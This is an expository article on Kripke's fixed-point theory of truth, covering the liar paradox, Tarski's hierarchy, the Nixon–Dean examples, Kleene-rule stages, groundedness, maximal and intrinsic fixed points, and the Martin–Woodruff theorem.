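# Kripke's fixed-point theory of truth and truth-value gaps

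## The liar paradox, Tarski's levels and the Nixon–Dean example

The fixed-point theory of truth is an account, in philosophical logic, of how a language can contain a predicate that means "true" and applies to that language's own sentences. Kripke set it out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), which he wrote in haste for a symposium. Robert L. Martin and Peter Woodruff independently reached a closely related result. Both proposals leave some sentences with no truth value, including the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." The standard view until then, held by the logician Alfred Tarski, was that the truth of sentences in a well-behaved language had to be discussed in a second, richer language. *Kripke on truth* (2011) ranks Kripke's paper as the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's work of 1935.

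### The liar and Tarski's answer

The paradox needs very little. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be a name for the sentence "λ is not true". The other ingredient is the T-schema, the principle that "A" is true if and only if A, for every sentence A. One instance is that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The contradiction then follows in five lines:

1. "λ is not true" is true if and only if λ is not true (T-schema).
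2. λ is the sentence "λ is not true" (self-reference).
3. So λ is true if and only if λ is not true (from 1 and 2).
4. Either λ is true or λ is not true (excluded middle, a law of classical logic).
5. By line 3, each of these alternatives leads to the other, so λ is both true and not true.

In classical logic, every sentence follows from the contradiction that λ produces. An older form of the liar uses "false" where λ has "not true", and deriving a contradiction from it also requires the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Dropping that assumption blocks the older derivation. The contradiction from λ is harder to avoid, because a sentence that is neither true nor false would seem not to be true.

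Kripke thought it hopeless to ban self-reference, though it looks the easiest of the three assumptions to give up and some philosophers have wanted to ban it. Suppose we give the name "Jack" to the string of marks "Jack is short". We can name a string before we interpret it, so there is no vicious circle, and the string is then a meaningful and true sentence about itself. Kurt Gödel had also shown that in a language with elementary arithmetic we can number the language's own expressions and, for any predicate in the language, construct a sentence that in effect applies the predicate to that very sentence. Self-reference is therefore as legitimate as arithmetic. Hawthorn (1983), in *The Liar and Theories of Truth*, adds that the paradoxes are the only grounds for the ban, and that they give no more reason to blame self-reference than to blame logic or the T-schema.

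Tarski kept classical logic and used the liar paradox to prove a theorem. If a classical language can describe its own syntax, meaning that it can state which strings of symbols are its sentences and how they are built up, then no formula of that language is true of exactly its true sentences. If there were such a formula, Gödel's technique would yield a sentence equivalent to the claim that the formula does not apply to that very sentence, and a contradiction would follow by the five lines above.

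The condition about syntax matters because a classical language can refer to its own sentences and contain its own truth predicate, provided that it is too weak to form a liar sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* describes a tiny classical language in which α names "β is true or γ is true", β names "α is true" and γ names "α is not true". Exactly one assignment of truth values satisfies every instance of the T-schema in this language, and it makes α and β true and γ false.

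Tarski's remedy for richer languages is a hierarchy. The lowest language, L₀, has no truth predicate. L₁ has a predicate "true₁" for the sentences of L₀, L₂ has a predicate "true₂" for the sentences of L₁, and so on. At each step, the higher language is the metalanguage, used to describe the lower one, the object language. "Snow is white" belongs to L₀, and "'Snow is white' is true₁" belongs to L₁. A would-be liar sentence λ, "λ is not true₁", also belongs to L₁. Since true₁ covers only the sentences of L₀, the T-schema for true₁ has no instance for λ, and line 1 of the derivation cannot be obtained from it.

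Tarski's hierarchy is mathematically sound, at least for the finite levels. To state that all the sentences "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", and so on without end are true, one needs a language above every finite level, and Kripke found that nobody had worked out in general how to define such languages. A more obvious objection to the hierarchy as an account of English is that English has one word "true" and no subscripts. A defender can answer that "true" is systematically ambiguous and that speakers attach a silent subscript each time they use it. Kripke uses his examples to challenge this answer.

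### Jones, Nixon and Dean

The examples come from Watergate, the political scandal that forced President Richard Nixon to resign in 1974. Jones says:

> Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false.

Nothing is wrong with this sentence. Ordinarily one would settle it by listing Nixon's assertions, checking each and counting. But suppose that one of the items on the list is this:

> Everything Jones says about Watergate is true.

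Suppose also that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split, say ten true and ten false, and that anything else Jones has said on the subject is true. Jones's sentence is then true if and only if Nixon's remark about Jones is false, because only then are most of Nixon's assertions, eleven out of twenty-one, false. Nixon's remark is true if and only if Jones's sentence is true. Jones's sentence is therefore true if and only if it is false.

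Suppose instead that one more of the other twenty assertions is false, so that eleven are false and nine are true. Most of the twenty-one are then false whatever the status of the last one. Jones's sentence is true, so Nixon's remark about Jones is true as well, and there is no paradox, although neither man's words have changed in form or meaning. Kripke concluded that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" can separate the bad sentences from the good ones in advance. Ordinary statements about truth are risky because they can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable enough, and the speakers may never find out.

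Kripke illustrates how easy this is to miss with a story about Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. Russell is said to have asked Moore whether he always told the truth, and to have regarded Moore's "no" as the only falsehood Moore ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, as Russell believed, the "no" was paradoxical rather than simply false.

The Jones case rules out a test for paradox, but a defender of levels might still hope to assign a subscript to every sentence that is in order. The second example is directed at that hope. John Dean, who had been Nixon's White House counsel, says:

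> All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false.

Even on its own, this sentence is hard to fit into fixed levels. Dean's "false" must have a higher level than every truth predicate Nixon has used, and Dean cannot know how high that is. Nixon may have said that Haldeman (the White House chief of staff) told the truth about Dean. The level of Nixon's remark would then depend on the level of Haldeman's, which may depend on the level of Dean's. If Dean chooses too low a level, his sentence won't cover everything he meant it to.

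Then Nixon says:

> Everything Dean says about Watergate is false.

Each man means to include the other's sentence among those he calls false. If levels are fixed, a sentence can be about the truth or falsity only of sentences at lower levels. For both men to succeed, Dean's sentence would have to be at a higher level than Nixon's and Nixon's at a higher level than Dean's, which is impossible. If the two sentences are at the same level, neither can be about the other's truth or falsity, and if one is higher, only that one can.

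Yet we can often work out who is right. Suppose that Dean has made at least one true statement about Watergate apart from his sentence about Nixon. Then we know that Nixon's sentence is false before we consider Dean's. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's sentence is true. If Nixon said anything else about it that was true, Dean's sentence is false. Given other facts, we would settle Dean's sentence first and find that Nixon's is true. The reasoning stalls only when all their other statements about Watergate are false. One of the two sentences must then be true and the other false, but nothing determines which. Kripke held that a statement should "seek its own level", which depends on what other people have said and not on its wording or on a choice the speaker makes beforehand. His own construction assigns such levels to Nixon's and Dean's sentences.

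### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge tried in 1979 to rescue the hierarchy by treating "true" as an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference shifts with context. The context determines the subscript. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), this happens through a pragmatic process of the kind Paul Grice described, in which hearers interpret a remark so that the conversation makes sense. Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, reports two of Burge's guidelines. Under "Verity", the interpreter chooses subscripts so that the T-schema applies as widely as possible. Under "Justice", the interpreter must not favour one statement over another without good reason, so Nixon and Dean, whose positions are symmetrical, receive the same subscript.

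Under Tarski's rules, giving Nixon and Dean the same subscript would not help, because "trueᵢ" (true at level i) cannot apply to sentences that contain "trueᵢ". Burge's "trueᵢ" can apply to many such sentences. One true remark by Dean can therefore make Nixon's sentence false at the level they share, as we would ordinarily conclude. This answers the argument as Kripke put it, but to build such a predicate at each level, Burge would need techniques much like Kripke's.

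Anil Gupta objected that Burge relies on informal pragmatics where one would expect rules. Gaifman thinks this vagueness is the lesser problem. Suppose that Nixon and Dean each say that nothing the other says about Watergate is true, and that none of their other remarks on the subject is true. Both sentences get subscript i, and neither is trueᵢ. A bystander who remarks that neither man's sentence is true seems to be right, but the remark only repeats part of what each of them said. To count the bystander right and the two men not, Burge has to evaluate the bystander's remark at a higher level. He lets context raise the level but does not say when or how far, and such shifts add up from one comment to the next. Gaifman concludes that the unstated rule for shifting levels explains these verdicts and that the subscripts add nothing to the explanation.

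Leonard, in *Burge’s Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, raises the sentence "this sentence is not true in any context". Burge had already answered a similar objection by saying that no English sentence generalises over the subscripts, because they mark the effect of context and are not words of English. Leonard replies with an example in which a person in Room 399, who believes they are in Room 398, writes on the board that no sentence on the board in Room 399 will ever be true. This sentence uses only ordinary English words. Burge could perhaps insist that "true" here, as elsewhere, takes a single level from its context, so the example seems less damaging than Gaifman's complaint. But we would still need a reason to believe that the English word has a hidden subscript, other than that it would block the paradox.

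### Sentences without a truth value

Kripke instead concluded from the two examples that if sentences are to find their own levels, we must accept that some may turn out to be paradoxical. We then have to think of a sentence as an attempt to state something, which can fail. The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. "The present king of France is bald" is meaningful, but because France has no king, someone who utters it today makes no statement, true or false. As Kripke reads Strawson, the sentence is meaningful because it lays down conditions under which it would make a statement. Jones's sentence about Nixon likewise always has a meaning, but it states nothing when the facts are unfavorable. Philosophers say that a sentence that is neither true nor false has a truth-value gap. Kripke treats this gap as the absence of a truth value rather than a third value.

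Others had already applied truth-value gaps to the liar. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966), van Fraassen developed a logic for sentences containing names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus". Two years later he extended the approach to self-reference using presupposition, where one sentence presupposes another if it has a truth value only when the other is true. Martin, in papers of 1967 and 1968, treated the liar as a kind of category mistake, in which a predicate is applied to something outside the range where it makes sense. Hawthorn reads both men as holding that liar sentences are ill-formed, and argues that this cannot be right. The Jones case supports him, since Nixon's other remarks can hardly affect whether Jones's sentence is well formed.

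These writers all planned to use a single truth predicate, which applies even to sentences that contain it, and to let paradoxical sentences fall into the truth-value gap. Line 4 of the derivation above then fails, because "λ is true" and "λ is not true" both lack a value. Allowing gaps does not by itself explain which sentences should have them, so Kripke took up a second idea, groundedness. He credited Hans Herzberger with explicitly introducing it under that name in 1970, based on joint work with Jerrold Katz, although he thought the intuition was older.

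To evaluate a sentence that says other sentences are true or false, we look at those other sentences. If some of them also use "true", we look at the sentences they are about, and so on. If this search ends in sentences that do not mention truth, and these determine the value of the original sentence, the original is grounded. "Snow is white" needs no search, and "'Snow is white' is true" needs one step. For the truth-teller, a sentence that says of itself that it is true, the search keeps returning to the same sentence. The truth-teller produces no contradiction, but nothing determines its value, so it is ungrounded. The same goes for an infinite series of sentences, each saying only that the next is true.

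If one sentence in a class is false, the claim that all of them are true is grounded and false, whatever the status of the others, so the search can end without checking every sentence. For the same reason, a single plain truth from Dean is enough to ground Nixon's sentence. Groundedness, like paradox, therefore usually depends on the facts. Tarski's hierarchy does not obviously guarantee groundedness either, since Kripke pointed out that one can construct an endless descending chain of classical languages, each with a truth predicate for the next one down.

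In 1975 groundedness was still only an intuition, and Kripke thought the literature on truth-value gaps as a whole likewise offered suggestions rather than theories. He wanted a precisely defined language that could describe its own syntax and contained its own truth predicate. Ideally, the method for constructing it would work for languages of any richness, whatever their other predicates. He also wanted truth in the language to be defined mathematically, as in Tarski's work, rather than left as an unexplained primitive. Of the papers on gaps he had read, he thought only Martin and Woodruff's *On Representing 'True-in-L' in L* (1975) came close to even starting to meet any of these demands.

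## How Kripke builds a language that contains its own truth predicate

Kripke introduces his construction through an imaginary learner who understands a language except for the word "true". The learner may assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence itself. At first, this rule helps only with sentences that do not contain "true". For example, a learner who may assert "Snow is white" may now also assert "'Snow is white' is true".

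The rule doesn't directly explain the sentence "Some sentence in the *Daily News* of October 7, 1971, is true", because that sentence contains the word the learner is trying to understand. But the learner already calls "Snow is white" true. If the learner finds it in that issue, they can infer that some sentence in the issue is true, and can then call this conclusion true too. In this way, the learner gradually comes to apply "true" to sentences that contain the word.

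The learner can never call the truth-teller true, because that would require asserting it first, and the learner could assert it only after calling it true. The learner also cannot say that the truth-teller is not true, because the rule would require denying it first. Kripke knew the rule had this effect when he chose it.

### Partial predicates and the strong Kleene rules

Kripke formalizes this picture by starting with a classical language that can describe its own syntax, such as the language of arithmetic. Each of its predicates is either true or false of each thing the language is about. He then adds the predicate "true", which may be neither true nor false of some things. It is interpreted by a pair of disjoint sets (E, F). The extension, E, contains the things "true" is true of, and the anti-extension, F, contains the things it is false of.

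For example, let E contain only "Snow is white" and F only "Snow is green". Then "'Snow is white' is true" is true and "'Snow is green' is true" is false. "'Grass is green' is true" has no value, even though grass is green, because "Grass is green" is in neither E nor F.

We also need rules for sentences whose parts may lack a value. Kripke took his from a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene. They are known as the strong Kleene rules:

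| Sentence | True when | False when |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | A is true |
| A or B | at least one of them is true | both are false |
| A and B | both are true | at least one of them is false |
| something is P | P is true of at least one thing | P is false of everything |
| everything is P | P is true of everything | P is false of at least one thing |

In all other cases, the sentence has no value. "If A then B" means "not A, or B". Under these rules, "Snow is white or λ is true" is true, whatever the status of the liar sentence λ, while "Snow is green or λ is true" depends on λ. Kripke regards λ as meaningful, so he can count the first sentence as true because "Snow is white" is true. If λ were meaningless, any sentence containing it would presumably be meaningless too.

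Kripke was surprised to hear people compare his use of Kleene's rules to proposals for abandoning classical logic. Kleene had applied the rules in ordinary mathematics, where some functions have no value for some numbers. The expression 1/0 has no value, but nobody thinks this refutes the laws of addition. Fitting (1986), in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, builds the same view into his notation. He marks some sentences T and others F, and leaves the rest unmarked rather than giving them a third mark.

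### The jump and the stages

The jump, J, corresponds to one round of the learner's progress. Given an interpretation (E, F) of "true", we evaluate every sentence by the Kleene rules. J then returns a new pair. Its extension contains the sentences that came out true, and its anti-extension contains those that came out false, along with everything that is not a sentence. Suppose "true" is undefined everywhere, which we write as (∅, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. "Snow is white" comes out true, so J puts it in the new extension. "'Snow is white' is true" has no value yet, so J puts it in neither set.

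A fixed point is an interpretation (E, F) that J returns unchanged, so J(E, F) = (E, F). The extension of "true" then contains exactly the sentences that are true under that same interpretation, so the language contains its own truth predicate. A sentence A and the sentence "A is true" are either both true, both false or both without a value. This does not make every instance of the T-schema true, as an MIT course handout, *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, points out. For example, "'λ' is true if and only if λ" lacks a value because both of its sides do.

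Kripke reaches a fixed point by applying the jump again and again. At stage 0, "true" is undefined everywhere. At stage 1, it is true of the sentences that were true at stage 0 and false of those that were false. Stage 2 uses the results of stage 1, and so on. No finite stage is the last. Speranski, in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*, illustrates this with a ladder of sentences:

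- 0 = 0
- "0 = 0" is true
- "'0 = 0' is true" is true

The first sentence gets its value at stage 0, the second at stage 1 and the third at stage 2, and the ladder continues without end. The claim that every sentence on the ladder is true has no value at any finite stage, because at each finite stage "true" does not yet cover some sentences on the ladder.

To continue, we count with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω (omega), followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. ω is called a limit because no ordinal comes immediately before it. At a limit stage we pool the earlier results:

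- Stage 0: (E₀, F₀) = (∅, ∅).
- Stage α+1: (E₍α₊₁₎, F₍α₊₁₎) = J(Eα, Fα).
- A limit stage: the extension is the union of all earlier extensions, and the anti-extension is the union of all earlier anti-extensions.

At stage ω, "true" applies to every sentence on the ladder, so the claim that they are all true is true. At stage ω+1, "true" applies to that claim too.

### Why the stages end in a fixed point

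Pooling the results makes sense only if later stages never overturn earlier ones. They don't, because the jump is monotone. If we extend an interpretation of "true" by adding members to its extension or anti-extension, every sentence that already had a truth value keeps it. We can check this by going through the ways of building a sentence:

- A simple sentence without "true" keeps its value, because nothing else in the language changes.
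- If "A is true" was true, A was in the extension and still is. If it was false, A was in the anti-extension and still is.
- If "not A" had a value, so did A. As long as A keeps its value, so does "not A".
- If "A or B" was true, at least one of A and B was true and remains so. If it was false, both were false and remain so.
- "Something is P" works like a long "or". The cases of "and" and "everything" are the same with truth and falsity exchanged.

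The proof works because the Kleene rules never use a part's lack of a value as grounds for giving the whole sentence a value. Suppose we used a stronger "not", which made "not A" true whenever A was not true, even if A had no value. At stage 0, "λ is true" would have no value, so λ would be true. At stage 1, "λ is true" would be true, so λ would be false. At stage 2, λ would be true again.

Because the jump is monotone, each stage extends those before it. Stage 1 extends stage 0, because "true" is undefined everywhere at stage 0. If stage α+1 extends stage α, applying the jump to both preserves this relation, so stage α+2 extends stage α+1. Fitting spells out the further step needed for limit stages. A limit stage extends every earlier stage α, so by monotonicity the stage after the limit extends stage α+1, and hence stage α. Since this holds for every earlier stage, the stage after the limit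 extends their union, which is the limit stage. A sentence that becomes true or false at one stage therefore keeps that value at every later stage.

The process must also stop. If every stage gave a value to at least one new sentence, there would be a different sentence for each ordinal. But the sentences form a set, and there are more ordinals than members of any set. So at some stage the jump adds nothing. That stage is a fixed point, and all later stages are identical to it.

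It is also the least fixed point, contained in every other. Any fixed point X extends stage 0. If X extends stage α, then by monotonicity J(X) extends stage α+1, and since J(X) is X, X extends stage α+1. If X extends every stage before a limit, it extends their union. So X extends every stage, including the last.

One can prove the same result without ordinals. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* lists twelve conditions on a set of sentences and takes the smallest set that meets all of them. One condition is that if the set contains A, it also contains "A is true". Fitting uses a general fixed-point theorem that Knaster proved for sets and Tarski extended, and thinks the ordinals obscure how simple the mathematics is. Kripke also knew of a definition without stages and thought it was probably simpler, but the stages give each sentence a level and make the construction easier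 to compare with Tarski's hierarchy.

The same method yields a predicate for satisfaction, the relation between a thing and a formula that is true of it. For example, the number 2 satisfies "x is even". Kripke considered this version more basic, but truth is usually enough if everything has a name, because we can say that "2 is even" is true instead of saying that 2 satisfies "x is even".

### Grounded sentences and their levels

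A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. Its level is the first stage at which it gets that value. "Snow is white" has level 0, "'Snow is white' is true" has level 1, and the claim that every sentence on Speranski's ladder is true has level ω. Kripke believed this was the first rigorous definition of groundedness. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, defines a grounded sentence as one that is true in every fixed point or false in every fixed point. The two definitions agree because every fixed point preserves the values of the least one.

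The liar sentence λ, "λ is not true", is ungrounded. At stage 0, "true" is undefined everywhere, so λ has no value. If λ has had no value at any stage before α, then it is in neither the extension nor the anti-extension of "true" at stage α. So "λ is true" has no value at stage α, and neither does its negation, which is λ. By induction, λ never has a value. The same argument works for the truth-teller without the step about negation.

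In *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*, Meadows turns the informal search for a sentence's ground into a method of proof. To show that a sentence of arithmetic with "true" is true in the least fixed point, we suppose its negation and break it down, branching where there are alternatives. The proof succeeds if every branch ends in an arithmetical falsehood. For λ, we start with "not λ", which leads to "λ is true", then to λ, then to "λ is not true", and back to "not λ". The branch contains both λ and its negation, but it stays open because Meadows lets only purely arithmetical contradictions close a branch.

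### Nixon and Dean again

Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Kripke writes both with "not true" instead of "false". This makes no difference for sentences here, because "A is not true" is true only if A is in the anti-extension of "true".

Suppose that Dean has also made one true statement about Watergate, that all of Nixon's other statements about it are false, and that none of these statements mentions truth. At stage 0, these statements have truth values, but none of them is yet in the extension or anti-extension of "true", so neither man's sentence about the other has a value. At stage 1, Dean's other statement is in the extension, which makes it a counterexample to Nixon's sentence, so Nixon's sentence is false. Dean's sentence still has no value, because it also covers Nixon's sentence,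 which is not yet in the anti-extension. At stage 2, everything Nixon has said about Watergate is in the anti-extension, so Dean's sentence is true.

The other cases work the same way:

| Their other statements, all of level 0 | Nixon's sentence | Dean's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One of Dean's is true, all of Nixon's are false | false, level 1 | true, level 2 |
| One of Nixon's is true, all of Dean's are false | true, level 2 | false, level 1 |
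| Each man has told one truth | false, level 1 | false, level 1 |
| All are false | no value | no value |

In the last case, each sentence can get a truth value only after the other does, so neither is grounded. If one of Nixon's falsehoods in the first case had level 7, Dean's sentence would become true only at level 8.

Another of Kripke's examples needs a correction. Suppose a sentence has the form "Every sentence that is P is not true", and the sentences that are P have levels 2, 4 and 13. Kripke assigns the whole sentence level 14. That is right if the sentences at levels 2 and 4 are false, since its truth value then depends on the one at level 13. But if the sentence at level 2 is true, it is a counterexample, and the whole sentence is false at level 3. If the first counterexample is the sentence at level 4, the level is 5. The level therefore depends on which of the sentences that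 are P are true, as well as on their levels.

### Comparison with Tarski's hierarchy

Tarski's hierarchy has a new truth predicate for each language, and each predicate is fixed from the start. Kripke uses a single predicate and extends it to more and more sentences in stages. At stage α+1 it acts as a truth predicate for stage α, much as each of Tarski's languages has a truth predicate for the one below. But the stages only approximate the language Kripke wants, which is reached at the end of the process. Continuing through the infinite stages, which are difficult to define for Tarski's hierarchy, only requires pooling the results of earlier stages.

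The resulting language also contains Tarski's finite hierarchy. Kripke defines "x is true₁" as "x is true, and x does not contain 'true'". This predicate has no gaps. If x contains "true", the second half is false, so the whole is false even if "x is true" has no value. For example, "λ is true₁" is false because λ contains "true". If x does not contain "true", x has a value from stage 0, so "x is true" has a value in the fixed point.

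We can then define "x is true₂" as "x is true, and x contains 'true' only as part of 'true₁'". Since "true₁" has no gaps, neither do the sentences built with it, so "true₂" has no gaps either. Repeating this step gives the truth predicate for every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy. A sentence whose only truth predicates are these is guaranteed to be grounded, whatever anyone has said.

This guarantee depends on Tarski's hierarchy having a lowest language. In 1975, Kripke mentioned endless descending chains of languages but did not know whether they could give rise to ungrounded sentences. Several writers thought he had relied on the compactness theorem to claim that such chains exist. By this theorem, a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets does. Models obtained in this way can contain non-standard numbers, which are larger than any ordinary number, so the chains might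 have seemed to be an artefact. In *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019), Kripke explained that he had instead relied on work by Joseph Harrison from 1968, and that his descending chain is a standard model.

He added that a paradox later published by Stephen Yablo was key to interpreting the result. Yablo imagines an infinite list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are false. None of them refers to itself. If one were true, all those after it would be false. But then the next sentence would also be true, because all those after it are false, and this is a contradiction. So every sentence on the list is false, which makes each of them true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Albert Visser showed in 1989 that a similar paradox can arise in a descending chain of Tarskian languages. Restricting each truth predicate to a lower language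 is therefore not enough to prevent paradox, and the chain of languages must also end.

Kripke's levels are ordinals, so no sequence of them descends forever. Yablo's sentences have no truth value in the least fixed point, because none has one at stage 0 and at every later stage each still depends on others without one.

### How far the process runs

If the original language is that of arithmetic, the process stops at the first non-recursive ordinal. Kripke stated this without proof. An ordinal is recursive if a computer program can arrange the natural numbers in an order of that length, by deciding for any two which comes first. The usual order 0, 1, 2, … has length ω. Moving 0 to the end gives an order of length ω+1, and putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives ω+ω. There are only countably many programs, so some ordinals are larger than every recursive one, and the first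 non-recursive ordinal is the smallest of these.

The process cannot end earlier because, as Speranski shows, one can extend the ladder of sentences through all the recursive ordinals, with new sentences receiving their first value at ever higher stages. A general theorem by Clifford Spector implies that the process goes no further, and Meadows gives a direct proof. Fitting remarks that one can think of the stages as a learning process that goes on infinitely long, "though not forever". No actual learner could complete even stage 0, which requires evaluating every sentence of arithmetic.

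Kripke also described which sets of numbers the formulas of the resulting language can define, where a formula defines a set if it is true of exactly the set's members. They are the Π¹₁ sets (read "pi-one-one"). A set is Π¹₁ if we can write its membership condition in the form "for every set of numbers, …", where any further "every" or "some" applies to numbers, not sets. One example is the set of programs that order the natural numbers so that every non-empty set of them has a first member. Formulas without gaps define only the sets for which both the set and its complement are Π¹₁.

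Meadows compares Π¹₁ sets to sets that a computer program can list, such as the theorems of a formal system with finite proofs. Π¹₁ sets play a similar role when proofs can be infinite, for instance when one may conclude that every number is P from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The set of true sentences in the least fixed point is as complex as a Π¹₁ set can be, a result that John Burgess presented in 1986. Speranski notes that similar arguments apply to the set of grounded sentences. Even in arithmetic, which has no contingent facts like those about Nixon and Dean, no computer program can separate the grounded sentences from the ungrounded ones.

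## Other fixed points and other rules for truth-value gaps

The liar and the truth-teller both lack a truth value in the least fixed point, but only the liar leads to a contradiction. Kripke captures the difference by looking at other fixed points.

### Starting with the truth-teller

Let τ be the truth-teller, "τ is true". Suppose that at stage 0 we put τ in the extension of "true" and leave "true" undefined for everything else. τ is then true, so the jump keeps it in the extension, and stage 1 extends stage 0. This is enough to ensure that the stages keep growing until they reach a fixed point, in which τ is true. If we put τ in the anti-extension instead, the same reasoning gives a fixed point in which τ is false.

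The same procedure fails for the liar sentence λ. If λ starts in the extension, "λ is true" is true, so λ comes out false and the jump moves it to the anti-extension. If λ starts in the anti-extension, the jump moves it to the extension. No fixed point gives λ a truth value, because one that did would also have to give λ the opposite value. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts, as it does for Jones's sentence about Nixon.

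Nixon's and Dean's sentences about each other are ungrounded but not paradoxical if all their other statements about Watergate are false. Suppose we start from the least fixed point, where those other statements are already in the anti-extension, and add Nixon's sentence to the extension and Dean's to the anti-extension. Nixon's sentence is then true because nothing Dean has said is true, and Dean's is false because Nixon has said something true. The jump keeps both values, so the stages lead to a new fixed point. Swapping the two sentences at the start leads to a fixed point with the opposite values. No fixed point makes both sentences true, since each denies the other. No fixed point makes both false either, because all their other statements are false, so one man's sentence can be false only if the other's is true.

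### Maximal and intrinsic fixed points

A fixed point is maximal if no larger fixed point extends it. Kripke proved that every fixed point is either maximal or can be extended to a maximal one. The truth-teller has a truth value in every maximal fixed point, because any fixed point in which it lacks one can be extended to a fixed point in which it has one. But there is no largest fixed point, since no fixed point can extend both one in which the truth-teller is true and one in which it is false.

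Some sentences have a value in only some of the maximal fixed points. An example is "Either τ is true or this sentence is not true". If τ is true, the sentence is true. If τ is false, the sentence is true if and only if it is not true, like the liar.

Maximal fixed points require arbitrary choices, such as whether τ is true. Kripke therefore also defined intrinsic fixed points, in which no sentence has a truth value opposite to its value in any other fixed point. His example is a sentence we can call δ (delta): "Either δ or its negation is true." δ is ungrounded because it could get a value only after it or its negation already had one. If we start with δ in the extension of "true", it comes out true and stays true. No fixed point makes δ false, because δ and its negation would then both have to be false.

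We can therefore take any fixed point X, add δ to its extension if it isn't there already, and continue the stages. The result extends both X and the fixed point we reach from δ alone. So the fixed point we reach from δ alone conflicts with no other fixed point, which makes it intrinsic.

A sentence can have the same value in every fixed point that gives it one, yet have no value in any fixed point that conflicts with no other. For example, "τ or not τ" is true in some fixed points and false in none. But under the strong Kleene rules it is true only where τ has a value, and any fixed point that gives τ a value conflicts with another that gives it the opposite value.

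Kripke found that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which gives sentences as many values as possible without arbitrary choices. The table compares it with the others under the strong Kleene rules:

| Sentence | Least fixed point | Largest intrinsic fixed point | Maximal fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true | true | true | true in all |
| δ | no value | true | true in all |
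| τ or not τ | no value | no value | true in all |
| τ | no value | no value | true in some, false in others |
| Nixon's sentence, if all other statements are false | no value | no value | true in some, false in others |
| λ | no value | no value | no value in any |

### Martin and Woodruff's theorem

Martin and Woodruff obtained maximal fixed points without using stages. Their paper, *On Representing 'True-in-L' in L*, appeared in July 1975, four months before Kripke's, but Kripke did his own work without knowing of it. They used the weak Kleene rules, under which a compound has no value if any part has none. "Snow is white or λ is true" has no value under these rules, though it is true under the strong ones. "Everything is P" likewise has no value if P lacks a value for even one thing.

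This rule causes trouble even for sentences that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose "yellow" is neither true nor false of abstract objects such as numbers. If our variables range over everything, "Something is yellow" has no truth value, however many yellow things there are. Martin and Woodruff therefore divide the domain, the things the language is about, into a finite number of sorts. Each variable ranges over one sort, and the expressions of the language, including its sentences, form a sort of their own.

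An interpretation of "true" partly represents truth if every sentence in its extension is true under that interpretation and every sentence in its anti-extension is false. It may still leave out sentences that have truth values. If it leaves out none, it represents truth fully. For example, an interpretation that leaves "true" undefined everywhere partly represents truth, because its extension and anti-extension are both empty. In Kripke's terms, the condition for partly representing truth is that the jump extends the interpretation, which τ met as a starting point and λ did not.

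The proof has four steps:

1. The jump is monotone under the weak rules too.
2. Take a chain of interpretations that partly represent truth, where of any two, one extends the other. Pool their extensions and their anti-extensions. Any sentence in the pooled extension was already in the extension of some member of the chain. It was true there, so by step 1 it is true now. The same goes for falsehoods, so the pooled interpretation also partly represents truth.
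3. Zorn's lemma is a principle of set theory about collections in which some members extend others. If every chain has a member of the collection that extends everything in the chain, then every member has a maximal one above it or is itself maximal. By step 2, we can apply the lemma to the interpretations that partly represent truth.
4. Suppose a maximal interpretation left out a sentence A that is true under it. We could add A to the extension. By step 1, A and everything else in the extension would still be true, so the larger interpretation would also partly represent truth. But then the original was not maximal. The same argument applies if A is false.

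A maximal interpretation therefore represents truth fully. Martin and Woodruff applied this to the truth-teller, which can start in either the extension or the anti-extension. They also showed that the liar has no value in any interpretation that represents truth fully. They noted that the weak rules are not essential. Their proof works for any monotone rules that agree with classical logic when every part has a value, including the strong Kleene rules.

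Kripke uses the term "fixed points" for interpretations that represent truth fully. Like Martin and Woodruff, he used Zorn's lemma to show that maximal ones exist, but the lemma doesn't show how a sentence gets its value. Martin and Woodruff's paper doesn't identify a least fixed point, so it doesn't define groundedness, and it doesn't build interpretations in stages, so it has no levels. Every maximal interpretation makes the truth-teller true or false, though nothing supports either value.

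The weak rules can also leave ordinary statements about truth without a value. "Whatever Nixon says is not true" means that, for every sentence x, if Nixon says x, then x is not true. Suppose the language contains λ and Nixon has never uttered it. Under the strong rules, "If Nixon says λ, then λ is not true" is true, because Nixon doesn't say λ. Under the weak rules it has no value, because "λ is not true" has none. The generalization then has no value either, whatever Nixon has said.

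Giving each man's statements a separate sort would not avoid this. One true statement by Dean would still not ground Nixon's sentence, because the weak rules also require a value for Dean's sentence about Nixon. Kripke was tentatively inclined to think the weak rules too cumbersome, and this example supports him.

### Supervaluation

Kripke's construction works with any rules that keep the jump monotone. One alternative to Kleene's rules is supervaluation, which Kripke took from van Fraassen. Given an interpretation (E, F) of "true", we consider every way of completing it by putting each remaining thing in the extension or the anti-extension. A sentence is true if it is classically true under every completion, false if it is classically false under every completion, and otherwise has no value. Extending the interpretation only rules out some completions, so no sentence loses its value.

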